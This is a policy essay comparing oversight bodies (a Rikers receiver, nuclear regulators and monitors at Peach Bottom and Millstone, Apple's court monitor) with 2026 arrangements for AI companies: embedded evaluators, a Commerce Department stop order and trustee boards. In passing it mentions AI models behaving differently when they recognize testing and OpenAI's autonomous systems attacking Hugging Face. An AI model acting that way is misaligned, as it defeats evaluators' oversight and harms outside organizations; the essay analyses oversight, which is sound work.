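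His November report, more than 400 pages long, added an example of how little the department's leaders knew. *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026) describes a security memo from July 2023 that told officers in a high-security unit to strip-search prisoners whenever they moved between their cells and the common area, which went beyond the department's own policy. One prisoner wrote of staying in a cell for days to avoid the searches. Martin's team learned of the memo only in October 2026, and the department told him that various leaders had not known about it either. The department agreed to withdraw the memo after Deml and Martin asked it to.

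Martin also reported some progress, writing that the arrival of Richards and Deml's team had "altered the dynamics within the agency" and improved cooperation, even though relations had broken down in September. A consultant working for Deml produced what Martin called the first reliable count of staff posts in more than a decade. The count matters because nobody can stop officers from abandoning their posts without knowing which posts exist.

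The outcome figures are harder to interpret. At least nine people had died in custody by late November 2026, compared with 15 in all of 2025. But the yearly count varies widely, with only about five deaths in 2024, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. Officers' rate of using force had fallen by 6% over a year, mostly before Deml started. Martin's November report also covers only the first half of 2026, and Deml had been at work for just three months of that period. Martin again called the pace of change "glacial".

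Deml easily passes one of the three tests of whether an overseer's action lasts, because he is still in office. Senior officials carry out his orders when he is specific, as they did with the directive and the memo, but there is much less evidence that officers on the housing units behave differently because of him. It will be years before anyone can tell whether his reforms outlast him, since Swain expects the work to take up to seven years.

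### Who answers to the voters, and who is left to run the jails

Critics of receivership object that it takes decisions away from elected officials. The legal scholars Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod argued more broadly in *Democracy by Decree* (2003) that long-running court orders let lawyers, judges and their appointees govern cities in place of the people voters chose. Critics can point to several of Deml's terms. The city must pay for his team, which is expected to cost about $10 million in the first year. He can ask Swain to override city laws and union contracts. His team may not testify before the City Council or give interviews about its work without her permission, so voters cannot easily question the person who runs much of their jail system.

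Susan Sturm, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *A Normative Theory of Public Law Remedies* (1991) that a court's intervention can be legitimate if the people it affects help work out the remedy, and if the judge stays impartial and gives reasons. Swain has met much of this standard. The city and the prisoners' lawyers had 30 days to comment on a draft of Deml's first plan, and she explained her rulings on their objections to his powers. But the officers who must carry out the plan have no formal part in the case. Deml met all three of their unions, but he could stop consulting them. By Sturm's standard, the officers' lack of a formal role is the weakest part of the arrangement, and the orders are failing at the stage that depends on those officers.

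In *Beyond the Hero Judge* (1999), Schlanger questioned whether courts and governments are really opponents in these cases. She pointed out that prison administrators often welcomed lawsuits because a court order helped them get money and authority that legislators had refused them. In New York, Deml's plan proposes about $50 million for programs run by community groups, which a reforming commissioner might have struggled to win alone. Voters also elected a mayor who favored the takeover. A receiver may therefore strengthen one part of an elected government against another, though this offers little reassurance to the side that loses the budget dispute.

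Democratic control matters less if the officials who hold it have ignored the law for nine years. Swain gave the city many chances to fix the jails in its own way, including through a plan the city wrote itself. The stronger worry is a practical one, that a receiver's reforms may not last. The Brennan Center imagines a receiver who improves a jail's medical care without consulting the government and picks only expensive reforms. When the government regains control, it drops them because it cannot afford them, and the prisoners have to sue again.

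Swain and Deml have both planned for this danger. Swain encouraged Deml to hand duties back early where he can, and required a written plan for sustaining the improvements in each area before he gives it up. Even after he leaves, her other orders stay in force until the city has complied for 24 months. Deml wrote in July that people should judge his work by whether the department can sustain the reforms "long after Court oversight ends". That is hard to achieve. For example, his consultant's count of staff posts will soon be out of date, and the department will have gained little from it unless its own managers learn to repeat it.

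Swain kept a city commissioner in place partly so that someone would be ready to take over. Martin Horn, who ran the jails under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, doubted that the arrangement would work, because Deml and Richards "serve different masters". The September directive supports Horn's concern, since no commissioner could have issued it if the receiver had full control. However, full control would have given the city's managers less practice at running the jails, which they must eventually take back.

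## Monitors and regulators: inspection, reporting and stop orders

Unlike Deml, who can run parts of a jail system himself, monitors and regulators have to give an organization's own managers a reason to change it.

Monitors and regulators first need access. An inspector who can enter a control room at any hour, read the logs and talk to staff in private may learn things that managers hide or have never noticed. The inspector also has to report to someone with power over the organization, such as a judge, a government agency or an insurer. If an agency halts operations, the organization loses money every day until its managers fix what the inspector found.

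A stop order also changes what staff can gain by resisting. OpenAI's employees could get back to normal work by defeating their board, but at a plant that a regulator has closed, a walkout would only prolong the closure. Staff there return to normal work by satisfying the regulator, whether or not they agree with its decision.

### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licensed the plant and its operators and could shut it down. American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's reactors. INPO could not shut a plant down, but its inspectors graded each plant privately and gave the results to the utility's chief executive.

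INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the years before the shutdown in a letter to the company's board, and the utility's president forwarded the letter to the commission (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors had told the company's leaders in December 1984 that the plant was getting worse. The inspectors noticed that plant managers hesitated to enforce high standards because they expected headquarters to overrule them. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest grade. In 1986 the commission fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors, and its chairman met the chief executive, James Everett, to express concern.

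Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the operators' shifts, hoping to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. People the company later interviewed said that one engineer could not get into the area around the controls, and that a crew had thrown a company inspector out of the control room and laughed about it afterward. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers. When that achieved nothing, they went to the commission.

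The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the tip on 24 March 1987, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. According to the commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would protect the public. One reason was that managers at the plant and at headquarters had failed to find and correct the problem.

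The company's own interviews suggested that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive on duty in the preceding months. Witnesses described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands, and one recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The six engineers had expertise and a place on every shift, but they could not give the operators orders or count on anyone at the company to back them. They made a difference only once they told someone who could shut down the plant.

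### How INPO's criticism reached the top

After the shutdown, the company removed Peach Bottom's plant manager, shift superintendents and many others from their jobs. Nobody at headquarters seems to have suffered any consequences. In September 1987 the company's leaders told the commissioners in a public meeting that the trouble was mainly at the plant, and the commissioners rejected this.

Staff meanwhile turned on the new plant manager. Their bargaining unit, the Independent Group Association, wrote to headquarters accusing him of intimidating employees, and copies of the letter appeared on walls around the plant. Some employees told INPO's inspectors that it could be his undoing. Pate blamed headquarters for the association's boldness. For example, the company had announced a new drug-testing policy by posting a letter to the association's president, without properly involving the plant's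 managers, which showed employees who had real influence.

INPO's inspectors returned that autumn and again gave the plant the lowest grade. When they presented their findings about headquarters, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganized.

Pate wrote to a committee of the board on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but held headquarters responsible for it. He warned that operators at other plants would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of its own people. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the commission. The insurer already made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of coverage. In his covering note to the commission, Austin wrote that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", though he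 accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior managers. He and Everett both left the company that year.

INPO had been making much the same criticisms for three years. The criticisms had more effect in 1988 because they reached people who could replace the chief executive, at a time when the company was paying for two idle reactors. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success. The title refers to the danger that an accident at one utility's reactor would hurt all the others, which gave INPO a motive to be severe with a member. But the Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure works much better when a regulator has already stopped the plant.

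The commissioners voted to allow a restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, or roughly $10 million a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The commission's $1.25 million fine was the largest in its history but only 0.5% of that cost. The commission also decided to fine 33 current and former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. It had never before penalized individual operators.

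The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) mentions two modest remedies, a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs. Many of the lapses had happened overnight, so the rotation may have helped as much as any warning.

Pate worried that the company would now have too many overseers. Its recovery plan had put quality inspectors on every shift and expanded several review groups. He thought some of this was necessary, but believed that employees would conclude from all of it that the company's leaders had no faith in their own managers. He found it "ironic" that the crisis had begun with an attempt to improve the control room by bringing in outsiders. He was probably right that the outsiders had weakened the managers' authority, but they were also the reason the problem was discovered.

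### Millstone and the fear of speaking up

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, managers punished employees who tried to report problems, whereas staff at Peach Bottom had concealed their own conduct. The commission was receiving around 50 allegations a year from Millstone, one of the highest figures for any nuclear plant. In March 1996 *Time* magazine put the story on its cover. Investigations by the owner, a contractor and the commission all found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017).

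By the summer of 1996 all three Millstone reactors were out of service and could not restart without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. In October the commission told the owner, Northeast Utilities, to write a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. The commission's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) also required the company to hire outsiders to watch how it carried out the plan.

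The commission required that these outsiders have no previous direct involvement with Millstone, and it had to approve their qualifications. They would report to the company and the commission at the same time, so managers could not edit the findings first. Their job would end only when the company had shown, through its performance, that it had corrected the conditions that led to the order.

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the firm. Starting in May 1997, the firm, the company and the commission's staff held about a dozen public meetings near the plant, according to a briefing to the commission in January 1999.

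To restart, the company had to show that employees were willing to bring problems to managers and that managers acted on them. This is hard to measure, because a fall in complaints could mean that staff have come to trust their managers or that they have become too frightened to complain. The commission therefore wanted monitors who could survey employees and audit how the company had handled individual complaints.

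Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes the same difficulty at another nuclear plant, whose vice president had heard that some engineers were reluctant to speak up and didn't want the plant to become another Millstone. In July 1996, 115 of the 130 people in the engineering department answered a questionnaire. Of these, 99% agreed that safety and quality were as much their responsibility as anyone's. But 85% thought too many people worried about being blamed for mistakes, and half said senior management made workers uncomfortable about raising concerns.

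Carroll, who helped run the survey, thought the numbers meant little on their own. People may worry about blame because their bosses are harsh, because they are anxious by temperament, or because they make a lot of mistakes. His team then interviewed supervisors and their subordinates separately, taking notes only on a flip chart that everyone could see. This is a useful model for a monitor, though the participants had volunteered and no regulator was waiting for the result.

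By May 1998 the commission was satisfied that Millstone had improved enough to restart one reactor, on condition that Little Harbor stayed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999). Little Harbor then reduced its involvement while the commission monitored whether the company maintained its progress. In early 1999 Diaz (1999) noted in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* that the company had sustained a healthy working environment for seven months with "minimal involvement" from Little Harbor. The commission lifted the order, but Little Harbor kept returning to audit the plant, and the commission's inspectors made three visits to check the working environment.

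This gradual withdrawal is a sensible way to find out whether a reform will last after its overseer leaves. Removing the monitor in one step would have left the commission dependent on the next whistleblower to learn of a relapse.

Little Harbor was only partly responsible for the change in Millstone's culture. *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, Carroll and Hatakenaka's study of Millstone over several years, describes a new nuclear chief executive who arrived to find a deeply fractured culture. It attributes the change to a combination of forces, including "an unprecedented regulatory fiat". The shutdown and the cost of repairs nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities, and any chief executive in that position would have listened to Little Harbor's consultants.

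### The monitor Apple fought

Apple had much less to gain by pleasing its monitor. In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in Manhattan, found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. The case shows how much a monitor can accomplish with a court's support and little cooperation from the company, though it didn't concern safety. Cote ordered two years of outside monitoring of Apple's antitrust training and compliance program. She chose Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, as the monitor and made Apple pay him.

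Apple soon objected to Bromwich's rate of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview directors and senior executives. Its lawyers argued that he was running an unrestrained investigation. Bromwich told the court that Apple was obstructing him. In January 2014, Cote refused to remove him. The next month an appeals court let him continue, but made clear that he was there to assess the compliance program and could not look for new violations. In 2015 the appeals court upheld Cote's refusal, but it criticized Bromwich for supplying a sworn statement that the government used against Apple.

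That October the Justice Department concluded that Apple had put a meaningful compliance program in place despite its poor relationship with Bromwich. The department recommended letting the monitoring end on schedule, and Cote agreed.

Bromwich therefore kept his post and largely got the program he was there to check, although Apple never accepted him. This was possible partly because a monitor can easily verify whether employees have taken a training course. Little Harbor, by contrast, needed to know whether frightened people would speak freely, and no court can order them to do that.

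### A stop order for two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Congress wrote the export-control laws mainly to keep sensitive goods and technical knowledge from foreign adversaries, but this order took a product away from its existing customers.

An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary system to give the government access to new models before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the government had nevertheless created a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

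Anthropic obeyed, and it is hard to see how its staff or customers could have forced a reversal as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. An employee who left for another American AI company would still have worked under the Commerce Department's rules. Customers could have switched to a competitor, but that would have hurt Anthropic, not the department. Threatening to leave puts strong pressure on a board, which controls only one company, but little on a regulator whose power covers the whole industry.

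Users and companies can still put pressure on a government through elected politicians. Withdrawing an AI model also inconveniences the public more than closing a reactor, because a utility can buy replacement electricity that works just as well. It also interrupts the work of businesses that have built products on the model. The longer a stop order lasts, the more of those businesses will have reason to complain to somebody who can change the regulator's mind.

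### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders have usually tested AI models only when they were finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal gaps in those procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

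One such problem came to light in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the purpose was to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, noted that Anthropic cannot veto METR's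 reports. It can, however, require METR to remove some confidential details.

METR's first major report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR said Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew how much was missing.

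A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason may well be sincere, but the refusal meant that elected politicians could not check a finding they considered serious enough to investigate. They also had no way to make Anthropic's managers respond to it beyond writing letters.

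OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior, and they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

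The table compares four of the monitors. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment.

| Monitor | Who chose it | Who pays it | Who can keep findings out of its public reports | Who can end its access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Harbor at Millstone | The company, with the commission's approval | The company | The company could not keep findings from the commission | The commission |
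| Bromwich at Apple | The judge | Apple | The court | The court |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, for confidential details | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce | OpenAI, for non-public information | OpenAI |

Judged only by who pays them, the AI evaluators look more independent than the earlier monitors, but they look much weaker in the last column. Northeast Utilities could not dismiss Little Harbor merely because it had lost patience, and Apple tried for more than a year to remove Bromwich and failed.

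Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can require safety changes and halt model releases. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Other monitors at AI companies could use this feature. It is the closest the new arrangements come to the nuclear pattern, in which the monitor reports to a body that can stop the work. Its force depends on whether the committee, which is inside OpenAI's own structure, is willing to act.

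### Who may talk to the monitor

The commission learned about the sleeping operators from a tip, and the monitor at Rikers Island learned about the September directive from an anonymous one. OpenAI's rules would make similar tips harder to deliver. If an employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who suspects managers of hiding something is unlikely to want the company informed.

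Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought interviews were essential because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

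Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and judges that they fall well short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

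One employee's complaint can be mistaken or malicious, which is a fair reason to require confirmation. In his memo about Altman, for example, Sutskever repeated secondhand claims he had never checked. But OpenAI would be equally protected if evaluators had to seek a second source and could keep the first one secret. The monitor at Millstone existed to find out what employees would say when they did not fear their managers.

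### The objection that monitors get captured

Capture happens when overseers come to serve the organization they are supposed to oversee. It can occur without bribery, for example when an inspector spends years among the organization's staff, depends on them for information and hopes to work there one day.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

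The most serious complaint is that the monitor's authority can be revoked. A bank, by comparison, cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their report. METR's November report is evidence against the idea that METR already does what Anthropic wants, since the finding was uncomfortable and METR told readers how much the company had removed. But that is only one report, and a company has no need to expel a monitor until a report threatens something it badly wants to do.

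Social ties are harder to avoid. Few people understand frontier AI models well enough to find problems that the developer missed, and most of them know one another. INPO had the same difficulty and used engineers from other utilities as inspectors. In such a field, it may be enough to exclude only people with a particular conflict. Kenneth Rogers, an NRC commissioner who had once been a director of Philadelphia Electric, abstained from the vote on restarting the company's Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

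Public regulators can also fail to act. *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, an article in the local newspaper The Day, reports that the commission documented problems at Millstone but cracked down hard only after pressure from politicians and the press. The commission's resident inspectors at Peach Bottom had not stopped the sleeping, and it was a contractor's engineers who reported it.

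Overseers can also be captured through their funding. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself admits pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire is also in an awkward position because it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

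The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a promising precedent for pooled funding. All the utilities paid for it, so none could silence it by withholding a fee, and each had reason to want the others inspected strictly. AI companies also have some reason to want this, because a disaster at one would bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for customers and guard their methods, whereas electric utilities in different states had few secrets from each other. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors whom every company trusted not to pass its secrets to rivals.

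The Millstone case suggests that company funding is tolerable if someone else controls the appointment. Northeast Utilities proposed and paid Little Harbor, but the firm had little reason to flatter the company because only the commission could declare the job finished. However, it had some reason to keep finding problems, since its fees would stop when the order ended. Open meetings were a partial safeguard because anyone who thought Little Harbor too harsh or too soft could come and say so.

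### The objection that regulators have arbitrary power

An overseer with enough power to resist capture may also be able to abuse that power. Apple complained that Bromwich had done so, and the appeals court responded by spelling out what he could not investigate. He stayed on, with a narrower job than he might have wanted. Courts can settle such disputes as long as a judge or a statute has already defined the monitor's task.

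The Commerce Department's power over AI models is harder to check. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for commenting on federal rules and challenging agency decisions in court. The exemption makes sense for urgent decisions about weapons technology, but it also lets officials take a product with millions of users off the market with little prospect that a judge will examine their reasons. An official could use the same power against a company that had merely annoyed the government, and companies that know this may give in on matters unrelated to safety.

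The speed of a stop order is not the main problem, because stopping a dangerous activity often cannot wait for a hearing. The commission gave Philadelphia Electric only 36 hours to comply, but it had published standards for running a reactor, gave its reasons, assessed the restart plan in a public document and voted on it openly. The company could therefore know what it had to do even if it disagreed.

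Managers need to know what would satisfy the regulator, both for fairness and for the stop order to work. A stop order changes behavior because cooperating is the quickest way to resume normal operation. If managers don't know what the regulator would accept, they can't tell their staff what to fix, and they are better off spending the shutdown lobbying.

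## Trustee boards at AI companies after 2023

A trustee board depends on an AI company's staff to carry out its decisions, whereas a regulator can stop the company's product without their approval. Anthropic's trustee board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the company's directors. OpenAI's is the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the commercial business.

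*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, examines the idea of giving someone the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever tried this within a for-profit structure: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI, and Anthropic. It ended in "spectacular failure" at Ben & Jerry's and broke down once at OpenAI, in November 2023.

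### What the Trust can do

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the structure the company adopted when it went public in November. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director can therefore vote in good conscience to withhold a profitable model, though another weighing the same interests could vote to release it.

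The Trust dates from 2023, when Anthropic closed a funding round and created a class of stock only for the trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the arrangements are meant to keep trustees from having any financial interest in the company, and that their power to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised more money.

Anthropic now has five classes of stock. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). "General matters" are those put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of three of the seven directors.

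| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
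| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' majority does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split the same way as the public's. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

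The trustees can hire and fire directors, but they cannot give orders to anyone else at Anthropic. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the October filing states that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Four days before that filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, said the Trust could block important decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate if the Trust blocks decisions through directors. Before the share sale, Anthropic's charter required the company to warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the step, or replace directors who refused.

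This makes the Trust slower than OpenAI's old board, which could dismiss the chief executive by its own vote. The trustees must find directors willing to act, and those directors must decide for themselves what the company's purpose requires.

### Trustees, directors and empty seats

The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. They choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board, so investors and staff have no vote on who becomes a trustee.

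The committee that receives the notice includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's control therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees first, though a right to notice is much weaker than a veto.

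Four of the five seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the group looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Two former trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had more experience of AI safety. The present trustees have enough standing for investors and politicians to take them seriously, but an engineer who has spent a year testing a model is less likely to accept a former central banker's opinion that it is too dangerous to release.

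*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, calling the Trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The effect probably depends on whether the founders stay committed to safety, and the Trust exists partly in case they do not.

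The Trust's majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter then in force. That left three directors chosen by the Trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under that charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Because the trustees left the seat empty, for more than four months the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on a question where he disagreed with them.

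Zinner notes that one of the four seats also requires additional approval, so the trustees are not entirely free to choose even when they act promptly. But Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. If the trustees became worried about a model, two directors they had chosen would be responsible for looking into it.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

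The power of Anthropic's Trust depends on who can overrule it, and commentators have reached different conclusions about this. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Three weeks earlier, loops had found nothing in the charter that would let other stockholders do so. The charter allowed the Trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's own consent and large majorities of several other classes of stock.

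The two readings concern different documents. Mowshowitz was reading the filing that introduced the founders' special share and the employees' voting stock. When loops wrote, neither existed, and loops expected a further, more interesting amendment before the share sale.

From the start, the design had included a way, outside the charter, to overrule the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a safeguard that required a supermajority of stockholders, a set share well above half. The required share would rise over time as the company's technology became more powerful and the need for commitment increased. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post that examined this account, added that a supermajority could amend the Trust and its powers. Stockholders who had held a large enough stake for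 long enough could also enforce the Trust's agreement, though this right probably matters only if the trustees break their own rules. The agreement was still not public on 7 October 2026, when loops presumed that it let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust.

The employees' stock fits Mowshowitz's reading. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Reuters, in Business Standard, September 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If the Trust's future is one of those issues, employees would decide it when the founders and trustees disagreed.

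KSL reports that the October filing also allows for the Trust's share to end one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Because the share has no expiry date, someone would have to decide to end it. That could be the trustees themselves, as under the earlier charter, so the provision does not prove that anyone can overrule them.

Mowshowitz's conclusion is the best available account of the structure since November, because it rests on a later document than the charter that loops read and fits the reported plan for employee stock. On this account, the founders need the employees' support. Stokel-Walker likewise found that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. The exact size of the employee majority required would matter in a close dispute, but perhaps not in a revolt like OpenAI's, which nearly all the staff joined.

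Trustees can be wrong, and employees who can lawfully correct them through a formal vote have less reason to threaten to resign. But a formal vote also makes the Trust weakest when popular founders and a united staff want to do something dangerous, which is when it would be needed most. Anthropic's employees might be able to defeat the Trust with a ballot, without having to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did to defeat their board.

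### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity. The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of that stake. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, signed that month, confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Anthropic's trustees can appoint and remove only four of that company's seven directors.

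The memorandum also explicitly empowers the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's structure gives its trustees no comparable power over a single product. Frazier had not seen any rule in Anthropic's prospectus that required managers to leave a decision about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

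Ordinarily, however, OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. If the committee disagrees, it has to step in, so it must learn of the problem in time. Toner and McCauley had complained in 2023 of not getting reliable information about safety reviews. The committee now has some sources besides management, such as the complete findings that Transluce has promised it.

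The committee's independence is harder to judge because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. These directors might approve a product launch in one meeting and have to consider stopping it in another. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thought the settlement was much better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

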